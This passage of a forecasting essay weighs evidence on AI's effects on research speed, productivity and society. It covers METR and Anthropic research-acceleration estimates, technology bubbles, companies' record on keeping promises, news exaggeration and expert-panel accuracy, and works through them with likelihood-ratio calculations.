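METR (2026) started a follow-up that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR concluded that AI was probably helping by then, but that the trial gave only weak evidence of how much. The 2025 result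 is therefore a poor guide to today's models, though it is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

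If AI leads a quarter of the work, progress could speed up by less than a quarter if people remain the bottleneck, or by much more if AI does its share very quickly. A better measure is how fast new models improve. METR, which had access to the company's internal information, found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's broader estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence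 that METR found most informative.

Even at an AI company, the gains shrink on the way from individual tasks to overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, since companies also train models with more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally,

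speed of finding better methods = √(labour × computing for experiments).

With computing held fixed, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate for doubling from four times to about ten, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so making each researcher ten times as productive would only double the speed of progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found a similar loss between the amount of code written and researchers' output. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and from this he inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with that estimate.

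A doubling is still remarkable, and it is more relevant to transformative AI than any sales figure because it may be the start of the self-improvement loop that the AI Futures Project predicted. OpenAI said in September that its agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in code and experiments.

### National productivity

The effect on the wider economy is hard to see. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly rates are erratic, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%. It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2%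 since 1947.

AI may explain some of the improvement on the previous cycle, but the period began almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may now be limiting productivity. Output grew in the third quarter while hours worked stayed the same. Companies may have been using AI instead of hiring, or they may have been cautious about the economy.

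A moderate effect would take a long time to show up in national statistics. If productivity growth normally strays from its average by about one percentage point a year, the uncertainty in an average over *n* years is 1 ÷ √*n* points. If AI adds half a point, the amount Cowen expects it to add to economic growth, the effect would take 16 years to reach twice that uncertainty, a common standard for a clear result. An extra three points would meet the standard within a year. The US figures are therefore good evidence that AI hasn't yet caused explosive growth, but they are too noisy to show whether it has had a small benefit or none.

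### Delay or missing abilities

There are two plausible reasons why such capable models have had so little measurable effect on the economy. One is that the gains are delayed. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth was about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s, then rose to nearly 3% for about a decade. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that official statistics record most of what companies spend on training and reorganization as a cost, so productivity looks worse before it improves.

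The other explanation is that benchmarks leave out abilities that most jobs require, such as judging whether a result is any good or deciding what to do next. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The two explanations imply different outcomes over the next two to three years, even if time horizons keep growing tenfold a year. If delay is the main reason, models' success on employees' own assignments should also rise quickly. Productivity should pick up first in software and at the companies that have reorganized most, while national growth might stay below 3% until 2029. If missing abilities are the main reason, models could have horizons of more than 1,000 hours and still fail a large share of half-day assignments. Productivity gains would then level off even in software, because people would spend most of their time checking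 the models' work and deciding what the models should do.

Ordinary national growth until 2029 would be compatible with both explanations. The gap between benchmarks and real assignments is more informative. Naam finds that it widened between June and October 2026, which supports the second explanation, although four months is a short period. The improvement in models' test designs supports the first. OpenAI's results already show that benchmarks omit something important, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do 27 hours of an employee's work. It is much less clear whether models will soon acquire the missing abilities.

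### How far the evidence should move a forecast

Evidence of capability overlaps with evidence from revenue, because customers pay for models that work. The ratios in the table therefore cover only what benchmarks, research results and productivity statistics add once a forecaster has counted usage and revenue. These ratios are judgments, as are the ones for revenue.

| Claim | Probability after usage and revenue | Further likelihood ratio | New probability |
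|---|---|---|---|
| People will go on using AI widely | 83% to 96% | 1 to 1.2 | 83% to 97% |
| AI will clearly raise productivity | 46% to 68% | 1.2 to 2 | 51% to 81% |
| AI will cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution | 14% to 25% | 1.5 to 4 | 20% to 57% |

Benchmarks add almost no support for the claim about wide use, which the usage figures already make very likely, and slightly more for the claim about productivity. Models that can do longer tasks could save more labour, but what businesses pay already reflects much of that potential, and the developer trials and national statistics are inconclusive.

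The ratio is highest for an industrial revolution because few earlier inventions could do research. Suppose the chance that AI would by now be proving major theorems and speeding up AI research was 60% to 80% if it is going to transform society, and 20% to 40% if it isn't. The ratio is then between 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%) and 4 (80% ÷ 20%). A claim made with 90% confidence still needs a discount of 78% at a ratio of 1.5, and 37% at a ratio of 4. Someone should stay near 1.5 if they suspect that Anthropic's faster progress comes mostly from extra computing power, or if they have already used AI's ability to do research to justify choosing a more favourable reference class.

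## Whether investors, companies, journalists and experts need different base rates

Most evidence about AI reaches forecasters through people with an interest in it. Companies promise products, investors put money into the companies, journalists report on both, and experts predict what will happen next. All four groups have been wrong about technology before, but about different things. A crash in technology shares means that investors paid too much, and a missed launch date means that a company was late, but the technology may still have changed the world in either case.

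### What a share price is a bet on

In February 2000 investors valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, which sold as much in a day as eToys had sold in all of 1999. eToys closed thirteen months later. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a history of technology booms, note that Toys "R" Us eventually went bankrupt too, under pressure from general retailers such as Amazon and Walmart. People who bought eToys shares lost almost all the money they invested, even though they were right that the internet would ruin traditional toy shops.

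The telephone shows the same gap between a technology's progress and its share price. In 1879 Alexander Graham Bell's company tried to sell shares with a face value of $100 and got only $50 each. Within months it had settled its legal dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, which agreed to stay out of the telephone business. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that the last shares then sold for $600 each. The telephone had barely changed, but investors had a much better idea of who would profit from it.

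Shareholders also receive only part of what an invention is worth. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that society's return on innovation is several times the innovator's own, so companies normally invest too little in it. Manias may partly make up for this by drawing a lot of money into new technologies, even though the last investors earn little. If he is right, a technology can earn shareholders poor returns and still bring large benefits to everyone else.

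Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They included innovations that never attracted speculators, because a list of bubbles alone can't show what causes bubbles. During the radio bubble, the price of a share in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effects on children's health, and the laser had no boom and bust either.

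In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch conclude that a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how firms will make money from an innovation, when investors can buy shares in firms that do little else, when a persuasive story about its future catches on, and when many investors are novices. None of these conditions measures how useful the innovation is.

Electric arc lighting had a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, though investors in both cities were backing the same lamps. The inventor Charles Brush lit up a square in Cleveland in 1879, and a small circle of wealthy local businessmen financed his company. They mostly held on to their shares, and other people could hardly buy any. In London, the stock exchange would list any company whose shares had a market, and buyers had two weeks to pay. British electrical companies attracted £7 million in the first five months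 of 1882, before their shares slumped. If speculation depends this much on how easily people can buy shares, investors' enthusiasm and crashes are both weak evidence about whether a technology will transform society.

### How often technology booms end in a crash

The base rate for shares is different. William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies from the last three centuries and found about 200 booms in which companies had to build a lot of physical infrastructure. Warren and Gildea report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

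This gives a prior of 25% that the AI boom will not end in a bust. Confidence of 90% in that outcome therefore needs a discount of 72%, unless there is evidence that AI is different. The difference Warren and Gildea propose is that AI revenue covers the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. If booms that ended well were twice as likely to have such revenue as booms that ended badly, the 25% would rise to 40% and the discount would fall to 56%. But AI also shares two traits with past booms that went bust. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outsiders are funding much of the construction, often with loans.

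Deutsche Bank's analysts studied 19 technologies, from railways to semiconductors, and published their findings at the start of December 2026. They look for five signs that a boom in shares is nearing its peak. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes them as saying that AI now shows three of them, and that more signs have historically meant a higher chance of a steep fall. The Chinese news agency Cailianshe lists the three: leading AI shares have doubled in two years, they have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over that period, and share prices are unusually high compared with companies' long-run earnings. In earlier cycles with three signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%.

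That 67% is the size of a typical fall, though people could easily mistake it for the probability of one. The first two signs largely measure the same rise in prices, so three out of five is less alarming than it sounds. A recession or credit squeeze has usually set off the crash, and the bank expects neither soon. Its analysts say that shares in information technologies have typically peaked, relative to the market, about 5.4 years after the technology's launch. Counting from ChatGPT, that would be the spring of 2028. They see no historical reason to treat a peak in a technology's shares as a sign that it will fail to reshape the economy.

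AI shares have already fallen this autumn, though estimates of how far differ. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis of 914 AI companies by the Chinese publication Beating on the website Huxiu, reports that Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks. Deutsche Bank's analysts mention only a recent pullback, and calculate that AI companies now make up about 30% of the value of America's 100 largest companies, down from 37% in 2025. If the other companies' total value had stayed the same, that would imply a 27% fall in AI shares. The 46% figure covers one company and comes from one source, so it should not be applied to the whole industry. Investors were also still funding AI, as Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19.

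### What a crash does to the technology

Railway investments crashed repeatedly, but railways still transformed the countries that built them. British railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845 and ended the decade about 65% below their peak, according to Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync*. American companies doubled the country's rail network from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, mostly with borrowed money. The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for a line to the Pacific, raised only $14 million, and began putting his depositors' money into the project, according to Ahamed (2026) in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. His bank closed on September 18, 1873. Within two years, a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest. Railways still drove American growth for half a century.

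Railways are a single case, and a famous success, but Gildea's count supports the same conclusion. When three quarters of buildout booms end in a bust, a bust is only weak evidence that a technology will fail. Suppose 70% of the technologies that transformed society had a bust, compared with 80% of those that didn't transform it. A bust would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.875, which would lower a 14% prior for transformation to 12.5%. An AI crash would matter a lot to shareholders, but it would give someone who had put the chance of transformation at 14% little reason to change that estimate.

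Forecasters can learn equally little from funding for a particular kind of AI. By Beating's figures, investors put $11.1 billion into self-driving companies in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023, and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Anyone who took the 2023 figure as a final judgment on self-driving cars was too hasty. Such swings are common. Beating made 84 comparisons of an AI theme's funding with the previous year's, and in 14 of them funding had fallen by more than half. By contrast, total private investment in AI has not halved in any year since 2013.

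A crash can still delay a technology. Ahamed estimates that the panic of 1873 set back the American railway network by half a decade. After London's electrical bubble burst, the gas companies helped persuade Parliament to pass a law that slowed the spread of electric light. The city stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had lights.

The delay matters for claims with a deadline. In the earlier example, a transformation with an even chance of arriving within 20 years had a 29% chance of arriving within ten. If a crash stopped all progress for the first five years, the ten-year chance would fall to 16%, but the chance of the transformation eventually arriving would not change. Few crashes stop progress completely, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

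### Companies' promises

Promises with a date are easier to score than share prices. Beating lists 239 public promises and predictions about AI that named a target year, made since 1958 by researchers, governments and entrepreneurs. It gives outcomes for 124 of them.

| Outcome | Promises | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4% |
| Partly kept | 17 | 14% |
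| Not kept so far | 89 | 72% |

The other 115 have no score, presumably because most of their target years are still to come. Dividing the 13 by all 239 would give 5%, but would count those 115 as failures. With a prior of 10%, a company's 90% confidence in its launch date needs a discount of 89%.

Many of the failures came from the car industry. In 2016 Ford said it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving technology. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities in 2019, but it didn't start charging passengers until June 2022, and then only in San Francisco.

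Beating concludes that when someone in AI promises something in three years, it will probably take more than ten. This rule comes from the unmet promises, for which the median ratio of time elapsed to time promised is already 3.7. Multiplying a company's promised wait by 3.7 is, if anything, still too optimistic, at least for promises like these. About 44 promises have gone unmet for at least 3.7 times as long as promised, and only 18 have been fully kept, which is 29% of the two groups combined. Counting all 17 partly kept promises as successes would raise the share to only 44%.

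It is less certain that other promises about AI are like these. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about self-driving cars, robotaxis and Tesla's Optimus robot, and kept five on time. The record is still poor without him. Other people kept eight promises on time and must have made at least 46 of the scored ones, so their rate is at most about 17%.

Self-driving cars distort the count more. They account for 95 of the promises, and companies have kept six of them. That leaves at most 12 kept promises, on time or late, about everything else. If all 95 self-driving promises are among the 124 with a score, companies kept at most 12 of the other 29, or 41%. The true rate is probably lower, because some self-driving promises are likely to be among those without a score. Still, a forecaster should hesitate to apply the 10% rate to software that a company can release without testing it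 on public roads.

Beating also explains why the dates are so often wrong. An optimistic timetable brings in money before the technology is ready, and many research projects could not get funding without one. A founder who gave an honest date might lose investors to a rival who didn't. This incentive affects statements about the future much more than statements about the past. American law punishes companies for lying in securities filings, so the revenue in Anthropic's filing needs far less correction than a launch date from the same company would. A single discount for all company claims would therefore be too large for the reported revenue and too small for the launch date.

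### News coverage

Nobody appears to have taken a large sample of old news stories about technology and checked how many of their predictions came true. The closest studies concern medicine. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet et al., 2017) found that later research confirmed just under half of 156 studies that had made the news. Newspapers preferred first results, which are the least reliable, and rarely told readers when later studies contradicted them.

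This is a useful warning about first reports, but not a base rate for AI. A link between a gene and a disease either exists or doesn't, while a story about a new AI product usually combines an accurate account of the company's announcement with a guess about what the product will lead to, and these need different corrections. When the guess also comes from the company, as it often does, the company's record of promises is the better guide.

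Much of the exaggeration in news stories comes from the press releases journalists work from. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared British universities' press releases with the research they described and with the resulting news stories. When a press release overstated what a study showed about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release did not.

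Ten stories about one announcement therefore give a forecaster little more evidence than one. Suppose an announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten articles that repeat it still have a combined ratio of 3, but someone who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 3 ten times, or by about 59,000. Werther and Cailianshe both covered Deutsche Bank's study of technology shares on December 1, in German and Chinese. A reader who came across both articles might feel that the warning had been confirmed, even though they described the same 19 technologies.

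A second article adds evidence if its reporter has tested the product, talked to customers or found documents that the company didn't provide. A short local report may contain more of this new information than many front-page stories.

The amount of coverage also depends on the market. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that American journalists wrote about the magic of electric light, while British journalists wrote about the chance to invest in it, and that this helped feed the speculation. A forecaster who treated the excited articles and the rising share prices as two separate signs would have counted much of the same excitement twice.

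### Expert panels

Experts usually have less to gain from a bold forecast than a founder does, and several groups of them have published enough forecasts to score. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge which of them had arrived in time. Fewer than half had, but the share was about 80% in computing and communications.

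If "very likely" meant a 90% chance, the list as a whole deserved a discount of at least 44%, but its computing forecasts deserved only 11%. The same two men made all the forecasts at the same time and with the same incentives, so the difference must come largely from the subject. Albright attributes it to computing's steady, long-lasting trends in cost and performance, which forecasters could extend. AI has similar trends, which is a reason to take experts' forecasts of its abilities more seriously than the average technological forecast. This reason doesn't extend to forecasts of AI's effects on society, because Kahn and Wiener's list was mostly about what people would be able to build.

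Japan has the longest series of expert surveys. Since 1971 its government has run a *Delphi survey* every few years, in which experts say when they expect various developments, see a summary of one another's answers, and then answer again. When researchers returned to the first survey about twenty years later, they judged that roughly two thirds of the developments had happened at least in part, but fewer than a third had happened in full. The success rate depends heavily on how one counts partial successes, as it does with Beating's promises. Many of the developments were also modest technical advances, which are safer to predict than a change in civilization.

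These older panels tended to expect too much too soon, but recent forecasters of AI have underestimated how fast it would progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the questions that had been settled by then from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. On the four questions about how well AI would do on difficult tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

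The same people underestimated progress in AI but expected too much in some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen, so they were not cautious about everything new.

The right size for this correction is uncertain because the four questions were not independent. A single surprise, the speed at which language models improved, could explain all four results. A result to which superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance is about 5 times as likely under a theory that gives it an even chance. Four such results, if independent, would favor that theory by a factor of about 700. The real figure is probably much closer to 5, which is enough to establish the direction of the error but not its size. A forecaster might reasonably double or triple the odds that a panel gives to AI passing a test by a certain date, which would raise a 10% chance to between 18% and 25%. But panels may have learned from their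 mistake, in which case adjusting a new forecast for an error made in 2022 would overcorrect.

The correction should not extend to claims about jobs or growth. AI can pass a test earlier than experts expect and still take longer than they expect to change a profession, as radiologists have found since Hinton's 2016 forecast. Moving all expert forecasts about AI to earlier dates would improve those about test scores but probably make many of the others worse.

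### Whether to replace the base rate or adjust it

A forecaster who knows a claimant's success rate can use it in place of the technology's base rate, or keep the base rate and treat the claim as evidence. The two methods give the same probability for a new technology of the same type as those in the claimant's record. Suppose 14 of 100 technologies succeed, and a company promotes ten of the 14 successes and 50 of the 86 failures. Of the 60 technologies it promoted, ten succeeded, or 17%. It promoted 71% of the successes and 58% of the failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.23. Applying that ratio to the 14% base rate also gives 17%.

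The two methods disagree if the company now promises something different, such as a routine improvement of a kind that succeeds half the time. Replacing the base rate with the company's record gives 17%, as if the improvement were as risky as the earlier technologies. Keeping the 50% base rate and multiplying its odds by the ratio of 1.23 gives 55%. This is far more sensible, because the company's record was low mainly because it had been promoting difficult things.

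A claimant's record should replace the base rate for heralded technologies only when the new claim closely resembles the old ones. Musk's record could reasonably replace it for his next robotaxi date, because he has made many such promises. Nobody has a long enough record of claims that AI will transform society, so the technology base rate should remain the prior for those. Applying both the claimant's record and the base rate in full would count the same failures twice, because companies made promises about most heralded technologies.

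Beating's count, like most others, can't supply a likelihood ratio because it lists only what people promised, and a ratio also requires the developments that arrived without anyone promising them. Until someone collects those, a forecaster has to estimate the ratio from the claimant's incentives. If 95% of companies whose product is on schedule say so, and 80% of those whose product is late say the same, the statement multiplies the odds that the product is on schedule by only 1.2. An admission of delay is much stronger evidence. If 20% of the late companies admit it and 1% of those on schedule also report a delay, perhaps out of caution, the admission multiplies the odds of a delay by 20.

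The table gives a starting point for each type of claim. The corrections for companies and AI tests are the least certain, because self-driving cars dominate the company record and a single surprise could explain the record on AI tests.

| Claimant and claim | Record | Usual error | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors: the AI boom won't end in a bust | Three in four buildout booms ended in one | Too optimistic about profits | Start at 25%; after a crash, lower near-term forecasts for the technology but barely change the long-term ones |
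| Companies: a product will arrive by a given date | 10% of scored AI promises kept on time | Too early | Start near 10% for similar promises, and expect a wait of more than 3.7 times the one promised |
| Journalists: a new result is important | About half of reported medical findings confirmed; no count for technology | Too much faith in first results | Find the original source, correct for its record and count it once |
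| Expert panels: an innovation will exist by a given date | Under half of Kahn and Wiener's list, but about 80% in computing | Too early, except in computing | Discount a 90% forecast by 44% or more in general, and by about 11% in computing |
| Forecasters: AI will pass a test by a given date | Average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% for results that occurred | Too late | Double or triple the odds, unless the panel has already adjusted |
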